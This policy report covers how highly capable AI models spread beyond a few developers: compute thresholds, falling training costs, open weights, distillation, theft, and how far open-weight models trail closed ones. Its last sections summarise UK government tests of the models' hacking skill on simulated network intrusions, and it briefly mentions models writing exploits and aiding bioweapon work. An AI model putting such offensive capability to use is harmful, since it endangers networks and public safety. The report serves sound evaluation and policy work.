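# Preparing regulation for the spread of highly capable AI models beyond a few developers

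## Who builds the most capable models, and what it means for them to spread

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and governments have written most of their rules for such models with those companies in mind. Many people who plan AI policy expect abilities now found in only one or two companies' models to reach many more developers and users within months or years, partly because training gets cheaper and partly because companies publish their models or fail to secure them. Regulators would then face more firms in more countries, along with some actors who answer to no regulator. Preparing for that means working out which legal powers, staff, tests and sources of information a government would need, and starting early on whatever takes a long time to build. People disagree about how fast these abilities will spread, and about how much preparation is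 justified before anyone has seen the harm.

### Models, weights and compute

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer or computer code. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that the developer's computers set during training. The computers usually start by running the model on huge amounts of text, comparing its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions on most subjects.

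Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific body of data. A company might fine-tune a general model on labelled examples of propaganda so that it detects propaganda better. Others can use the same procedure to strengthen an ability the original developer preferred to leave weak. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, so most of the expensive work is already done for anyone who has the weights.

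Developers measure that work as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. A figure of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations, recurs in policy debates. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of creating the most advanced models of its day at tens of millions of dollars and notes that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to use or misuse such a model than to make one.

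The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" only for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the training. The difference between open-weight and open-source models is easy to miss in public debate, where "open" nearly always means downloadable weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

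### Who leads in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are ahead. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its general index, with 65 points (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61 points. All three models are closed, and their order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law.

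The best open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models and puts it about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

These rankings cover only what the public can use, and the leading laboratories have stronger models in house. In early December 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own measure of general ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the charts. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that also included an unreleased model.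 *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes staff at both companies who doubt that their strongest models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use. A model that stays inside the company has no customers and no published weights, so outsiders can gain its abilities only by stealing it or by training a model that is as good.

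### Four meanings of "spread"

A frontier model here means one at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at a given date. Diffusion is growth in the number of actors who can build, hold or freely use a model of a given capability. This definition covers several different events, and a rule that deals well with one may do nothing about another.

**More actors can train such a model.** OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the leading language model, in May 2020. DeepMind appears to have built a stronger one, Gopher, by December of that year without needing OpenAI's weights, but did not announce it until December 2021. A regulator who watched for product launches would have learned of the second developer a year late, which is the argument for a reporting duty that begins with training. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation, favour a registry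 in which developers report both planned and finished models, including each model's training compute, test results and security practices.

**More actors can download a highly capable model.** A single company can make this possible by publishing a model's weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and said it would publish the full weights by July 27. Publication would allow other organisations to host and modify the model. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a rule about publication has to take effect before the upload. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026) on October 27, and its weights came out on November 4. A government that began its tests when the public first saw either model would have had little more than a week before the weights were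 due or released. People who download a model may also be unable to run it on their own machines. The largest models seldom run on consumer hardware, so most people who want to run one must rent computers.

**More actors can use a highly capable model through a service.** Anyone with an account can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI keeps the weights, and can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. Rules suited to this kind of access work through the provider. For models that have both dangerous and safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues list identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications and close monitoring after release. These measures all stop working once the user has a private copy of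 the model.

**Someone steals a model.** In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. This was a leak by people with access rather than a break-in, but it still made a model meant for limited release generally available. Theft can also happen before a model has any users, when a system of approvals for product launches would not yet apply to it. The remedy is security at the laboratory. Toner and Fist thought rules against model theft were the closest to ready of the stricter requirements they considered, because standards for other kinds of software already cover much of what is needed. They mention simulated attacks, programmes against disloyal insiders and secure storage of the weights.

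One route can also lead to another. If a thief posts stolen weights online, anyone can download them. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University took sample answers from an OpenAI model, which they could reach only through a service, and used them to fine-tune LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Later research found that the imitation fell short of the original, so the $600 did not buy a model equal to ChatGPT. Still, the case shows that customers of a service can become developers, so a regulator cannot simply leave each route to a separate office.

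The spread of capable models to more holders is different from the adoption of AI in the economy, which people also call diffusion. Adoption concerns how many firms and workers use AI, and how they use it. A model can be on sale to everyone and still go unused for most work; Kan and colleagues remark that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Use can also surge while only one company holds the model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand, and nobody outside the company was supposed to have the weights then. Economists who study adoption want totals and averages, but for someone worried about a home-made pathogen, one copy in the wrong hands matters more than widespread office use.

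### Why early proposals aimed at a few large developers

The first detailed proposals for regulating frontier models, published in 2023, were based on the expectation that the next generation of models would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, as well as scarce staff. Rules for those models would therefore fall on what *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's summary of a longer paper, called a "handful of well-resourced companies", and would barely affect other developers.

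Training compute looked like a good way to identify those companies. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet be sure what the model will be able to do. Among models of the same type, compute also tracks ability fairly closely, and anyone who can pay for that much compute can presumably pay for compliance too. Toner and Fist added that frontier training took place in large data centres controlled by a few companies, where a regulator could find it. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, which was perhaps more than anyone had then used for a single model.

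The 2023 paper also anticipates that models below a fixed threshold will grow steadily more capable, because better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. It suggests lowering the threshold by formula as this happens. The prediction has proved correct. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. An exemption for everything under 10^26 FLOP, which the paper suggested as a starting point, would have covered some of the best models in the world. This does not mean that anyone could have made them, because the figure covers one training run and leaves out the experiments, data and staff behind it.

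The word "frontier" is also ambiguous. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current cutting edge from models above some fixed level of risk. A rule for cutting-edge models always covers a few developers, while a rule tied to a fixed level of risk will in time cover models far behind the best as the field advances. Anderljung and colleagues define "frontier AI" by risk, as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. That definition fits the reason for regulating, but it also means that the rules will cover more developers if those abilities spread, even though the argument for the rules began from how few developers there were.

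### The 2023 blueprint and its limits

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues had 24 authors from universities, research institutes, a law firm and several AI companies, and later proposals have borrowed much of its structure. It sets out three building blocks:

- **Safety standards.** Developers, academics and civil society would work out what a careful developer must do, including tests for dangerous abilities and review by outside experts. Governments could later make the standards binding.
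- **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers are building, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Compliance.** The options run from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to impose fines, to a licence for deploying a frontier model and possibly for developing one. The authors would keep licences for the activities with the highest risk.

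The authors argue that three problems make all this necessary. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and safeguards on a model in use can fail. The third problem, which they call the proliferation problem, is that models can spread quickly to people regulators can't reach. This can happen through open release, through theft, or when another developer reproduces the result, which at the time commonly took one to two years. In their examples, the delay ranges from none, for an image generator whose maker published it, to about two years, for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They warn that these cases may not be typical. The problems also compound, because if a dangerous ability is discovered only after a model's release, it is too late to contain the model.

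The building blocks only partly address the proliferation problem. They can stop a registered developer from releasing a dangerous model and make the model harder to steal. They do little about a second developer abroad who reaches the same level a year later, unless that developer's government has similar rules. Without such rules, the building blocks only gain time, and the value of that time depends on how people use it. The paper leaves that work mostly to others, though it gives one example, the screening of orders by companies that make DNA.

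Some of the authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and costly entry requirements can protect companies already in the market. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion about this "healthy". The longer paper lists industry capturing the regulator and power concentrating among licensed companies as risks of its own proposal.

The paper's most important concession is that its scheme relies partly on the assumption that highly capable models will keep needing large resources. If such models came within reach of "millions of actors rather than a handful", the paper says, the best approach might change significantly, with more effort going into rules for the use of models and protection against dangerous uses that nobody can prevent. It does not say what should happen at the numbers in between, which regulators now have to plan for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by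 Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Regulators could license and inspect a few dozen capable developers, but one government could not manage that many, spread across so many countries, through personal contact with each.

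## Why a given level of capability becomes cheaper and more widely held

People who expect many more actors to hold highly capable models usually reason from three premises:

1. The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls every year.
2. Actors who can't afford even the lower cost can often get round it, by downloading published weights, training on a stronger model's outputs, copying published methods or stealing.
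3. Some dangers arise as soon as a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether or not anyone has a better one.

If all three hold, many more people will eventually have access to dangerous capabilities that only a few companies' models have today. Most of the objections are about how long this will take, and estimates differ by years.

### How spending turns into performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the argument about cost into a simple equation. A developer spends an amount of money, i, on computing. One function, f_h, turns the money into compute, and another, f_a, turns the compute into performance, p:

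p = f_a(f_h(i))

The hardware function f_h depends on how much computing a dollar buys, and the algorithm function f_a depends on how good the training methods are. Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. The model's practical abilities are harder to predict, and a new ability may appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

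Over time, chip makers sell more computing per dollar, and researchers find methods that get more out of each operation. A developer that spends the same amount next year as this year will therefore reach higher performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. It could also reach this year's performance again for less money, which is the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the performance effect moves the curve up. Because performance rises with spending, the same shift also moves the curve to the left, which is the access effect.

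The cost of reaching a given level of capability can fall steeply. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with some "Capability X". The company gets there later and the individual later still, by which time the large investor has gone far beyond X. The illustration assumes that each one's annual spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from every improvement and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. None of these assumptions is true, and Pilz and colleagues later relax all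 three.

### How fast the cost has been falling

Hardware is the easier part to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025 and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI development. On average, a dollar bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figures use the makers' stated peak speeds, which real training runs don't reach.

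Estimates of progress in algorithms, which usually include better training data, are far less certain because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 tests, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends on how much extra compute improves capability when the methods stay the same, which they could work out for only three families of models, all from Meta. Depending on the family used, the estimate ranged from no reduction in compute to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

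*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached, while frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the best performance anyone can get. Catch-up progress is the kind that matters for diffusion, and it may well be faster, since followers can learn from an existing model and already know that the goal is attainable.

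To measure catch-up, Scher chose a series of levels on Artificial Analysis's index and tracked the smallest training run known to have reached each one over time. At the median level, the size of that run fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave about 60-fold, but the weights were subjective and the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. Taking other research into account, Scher guesses 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

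A reader objected that two models known for inefficient training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. Other objections stand. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, and many newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

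The lowest of the recent estimates comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train a notable 2023 model, the results imply an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At very small scales,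 the total gain over those eleven years was under a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year at most.

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better data or on the later stages of training, while Scher's figures include both. Their largest runs used around 10^18 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach 10^22. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole literature and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on several of the studies under review, says the figure might have been different on another day. Company insiders know more about their own training runs, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

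### What the estimates imply for a smaller developer

Suppose an ability first appears in a model that cost C to train, and a smaller actor has a budget of B. If a dollar buys h times as much computing each year, and the same result needs a times less of it, the cost falls by a factor of h × a a year. After t years it is C/(h × a)^t. Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years = ln(C/B) / ln(h × a)

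If C is $100 million, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost, and B is $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. With h at 1.49 and a at 2.1, it falls by a factor of 3.13 a year, so the wait is ln(100)/ln(3.13), or 4.6/1.14, which is 4.0 years. With a at 20, the yearly factor is 29.8, and the wait is 4.6/3.39 years, or about 16 months. The table gives the wait for the other estimates.

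| Estimate of the yearly gain from algorithms | a (range given) | Years for a $100 million run to cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No gain at all, better chips only | 1 | 11.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at about 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 (2–50) | 1.7 |
| Scher, own guess | 20 (2–200) | 1.4 |
| Scher, highest headline figure | 60 | 1.0 |

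Uncertainty about hardware has little effect on the four-year wait, which ranges from 3.7 to 4.4 years across the whole confidence interval for h. The size of the budget matters much more. An individual with $10,000 would wait eight years at the slower of the two worked rates and 2.7 years at the faster.

Scher's data also give a more direct estimate for GPT-4's own level. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index, and the compute needed to reach 20 fell 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate the wait is 1.8 years, which is in the middle of the table and is probably the most relevant figure for a developer who is free to learn from other people's models.

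The formula covers only the computing for the final training run, and a developer's other costs may not fall at the same rate. It also assumes the small actor benefits from better methods as much as anyone else.

### Ways round the cost of training

A person who downloads published weights pays nothing for training and needs only the hardware to run the model. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The cost is already trivial for some attacks, and Scher cites research in which language models wrote working exploits for software flaws at about $24 each. The reader who had questioned the data on Grok 3 replied that the hardest tasks current models can do cost much more, so price still matters. Published weights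 may therefore let an amateur use a model's full ability on short tasks well before they can afford to use it on long ones.

Distillation makes training cheaper but not free, because the developer still has to train a smaller model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A developer with the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next word, which carry more information than the answer alone. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute.

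Studies of algorithmic progress typically count the compute used for the student model in distillation but not for the teacher, which is one reason for the very high estimates. This is the right way to count for someone worried about diffusion, because the follower doesn't pay for the teacher, although somebody else must. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper but doesn't by itself produce a higher one. It therefore helps followers catch up but does much less for leaders.

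It is uncertain how much of the catching up is explained by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI thinks ordinary progress in methods explains much of this, and that distillation may have added a good deal. The owner of a closed model can also refuse to serve anyone it suspects of copying the model, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

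Published research lets developers behind the leaders learn their methods. Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind researchers published the correction in 2022, so any developer could use both. Leading companies have since become much more guarded. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected methods to spread from then on mostly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

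The last route is theft, which Pilz and colleagues say competitors, states and major terrorist groups might attempt. The thief avoids the whole cost of training but still needs enough hardware to run the model, which is less of an obstacle for a state than for a small group. Theft removes the wait for anyone who holds the copy, but the formula above leaves theft out because break-ins don't follow a yearly trend.

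### Dangers that need only a fixed level of ability

Cheaper models matter to regulators because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do serious harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems of the day, for example because a government wants to know how close developers are to AI that matches people at most tasks. A fixed-capability target covers any system with a particular ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and the number of such systems grows every year.

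Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can keep track of uranium and enrichment plants because a bomb needs a lot of both. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Rules based on training compute face the same problem, even if governments keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. It warns that such rules would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

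*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer, whose spending grows by a factor g each year, with a small one whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from chips that improve by a factor h each year and methods that improve by a factor a. Measured in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra operations, the small developer's resources grow by a factor of h × a each year and the leader's by g × h × a. After t years the leader has g^t times as much effective compute, a ratio that grows without limit. But the small developer's effective compute also grows without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed level.

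Whether the difference in performance closes depends on the measure. If the measure has a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100, both developers approach the ceiling and the difference shrinks towards zero. If it has no ceiling, the difference disappears only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Even closely related measures of the same model can differ in whether they have a ceiling. Its success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, but the length of the longest task it can manage has no obvious limit.

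In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, although the best programs may go on improving for a long time. Those improvements are needed to beat the best programs, but not to beat a human.

Fogelson and colleagues think some dangers require only a fixed level of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological or chemical weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds little. Other dangers have no natural limit, such as the number of targets someone can attack at once, or depend on the opponent, such as the ability to adapt to active defenders. An attacker with last year's model may fail against a defender with this year's.

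Toner puts attacks on critical infrastructure in the fixed group, along with biological weapons. This classification seems right for a water company that rarely updates its software, because its weaknesses remain while the tools to exploit them get cheaper. It is less convincing for a bank with a good security team and access to the newest models. The premise is therefore strongest for biology and only partly true of cyberattacks.

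In biology, reaching a dangerous level of capability may never have required much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that such specialised tools could help design weapons. A policy built around large general models would fail to cover these tools from the start.

### Which obstacles delay the spread and which could prevent it

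An obstacle that multiplies a small actor's costs by a constant factor delays that actor by a fixed time. If the cost of a capability falls tenfold a year, an actor whose costs are ten times higher reaches it a year later. To prevent the spread altogether, that factor would have to keep growing as fast as h × a, or the improvements would have to stop. Most of the usual objections don't show that either would happen.

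The best models are getting more expensive to train, even as last year's level of capability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in the cost of frontier training at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in training compute at fivefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for compute. The two figures are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar yields a little over five times the compute. When an ability first appears in a later, costlier model, its cost therefore has further to fall. If the first model costs $1 billion instead of $100 million, the wait in the worked example grows by two years at the slower rate and by eight months at the faster.

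Concentrated compute helps the leading developers stay ahead, but it does less to keep any particular ability out of others' hands. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Differences in training compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and the best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. A developer without access to huge data centres is therefore unlikely to take the lead, and governments that restrict chip sales rely on this. However, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for any ability with a ceiling, such restrictions only delay a rival who still benefits from some improvement in chips and methods.

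Gundlach and colleagues' findings are a more serious challenge, because they cast doubt on whether small developers benefit from better methods at all. If better methods help mainly at large scale, a developer with a fixed budget gains much less than the headline figures suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise a model's capability only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. A small developer would then have to rely on cheaper chips. In the worked example that takes eleven and a half years, which is long enough to change most plans but does not prevent the capability from spreading.

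There are good reasons to think the true effect is milder. The smallest scale at which Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains was about 10^15 FLOP, which one modern chip can perform in a few seconds and which is around a hundred million times less than GPT-3 took. Models of that size are too small to be a concern. Mertens and colleagues studied real models and found that the compute major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had fallen 50-fold in at most a little over two years. That is at least about sixfold a year, at a level well below the frontier. Better data and distillation may account for some of the difference. The bias towards large scale could also reflect what rich laboratories chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers who are short of compute might find methods suited to small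 training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent.

Secrecy slows followers by a measurable amount. In the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues describe, methods private to one company contributed about as much as methods the whole field shared. Shared methods alone accounted for a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. In the worked example, a developer relying only on shared methods would wait about three years. Fogelson and colleagues add that secrecy could stop followers from catching up only if shared progress fell to zero.

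Private hardware has a similar effect. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, if it is priced at what Google pays its manufacturers. Outsiders who rent Google's chips pay more. Even at the slower rate, a 2.5-fold disadvantage would delay them by less than ten months.

The handicap from lacking skilled staff is harder to quantify. Pilz and colleagues stress that large training runs are difficult to engineer and that money for compute doesn't guarantee a good model. As a rough indication of the handicap's size, Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient major developer in their data got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small one. Even among models from the same company, those near the top of the range were some 40 times as efficient as those near the bottom, so experience in one project doesn't ensure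 success in the next. A 60-fold handicap adds 3.6 years to the wait at the slower rate and a little over a year at the faster. This is probably the largest of the constant handicaps. A group with no experts may be unable to train a model from scratch, and would then depend on somebody else's weights.

Only a general halt in progress would prevent capability from spreading through cheaper training. As h and a approach 1, the logarithm of their product approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on energy, chip supply or compute itself could also slow algorithmic progress, since so much of it came from growth in scale. There is little sign of such a slowdown yet, and Epoch AI expects training compute to keep growing through 2030.

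Developers might also stop publishing weights. A company with a few million dollars and a competent team would then wait perhaps one to four years for each new level of ability. An individual with $10,000 would lose much more, waiting several years for abilities that published weights would have provided on the day of release. A general end to publication would therefore limit access to dangerous abilities mainly for the people least able to train a model themselves.

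Every developer would also have to withhold publication, since a single developer in any country that reaches the capability level and publishes ends the delay for everyone. Because of the access effect, the number of developers able to do this grows every year, and some of them work under governments that encourage publication.

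## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Planners therefore want to know how long open-weight models usually take to match a closed model's capabilities. Most measurements of this lag from 2026 fall between two and seven months. Much of the variation comes from the choice of test, and some comes from the choice of start and end dates.

### How to count the lag

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a stated test. Suppose an open-weight model scores s, and its developer publishes the weights on day d. Then:

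lag = d − (the first day a closed model scored s or more)

Raschka applies this rule to an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to score at least that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 368, but Kimi's lag is still 64 days because it is measured from the first closed model to reach 337.

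Raschka's figure of about three months comes from the same comparison on December 3, when the lag was 93 days. The extra 29 days are the time since Moonshot published. A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open-weight model comes out. At publication, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. These releases, from July 2024 to December 2026, show no steady trend.

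The lag can also be measured to the day a model first goes on sale. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would be at most 56 days, since it was on Artificial Analysis's index by October 27. For a regulator worried about people stripping out safeguards, the right end date is the day the weights are released, because nobody outside the company can alter the model before then.

The choice of starting date can make a bigger difference. Published lags nearly always start from a closed model's public release, because outsiders can see that date. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had finished training Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi's lag would be four months from the end of training, rather than two months from release.

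Some models have only a limited release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. It released the successor, Mythos 5, in June, also with restrictions. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). For most of the world, Mythos therefore has no public release date from which to measure how far open-weight models trail it.

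### The British study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in these skills. It covers two Chinese open-weight models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about two months earlier.

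AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight suit a specialist with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

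GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

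GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The test can't distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to carry out a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. On this range, V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind, and possibly much more.

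AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for a smaller gap is better on the narrow tasks than on the ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

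The open-weight models were cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full run of 100 million tokens on a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved | $12.50 | $0.28 |

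An attacker could buy about 70 full runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Repeated runs help with tasks V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with a step it can never get past. AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have been different.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later in July, AISI tested Kimi K3 together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It does not give the lag in months. The step numbers are not proportional to ability because, as TechInformed explains, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step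 17 is less than halfway through the work.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 had therefore caught up with them in being able to take over the simulated network at all, but not in doing so reliably.

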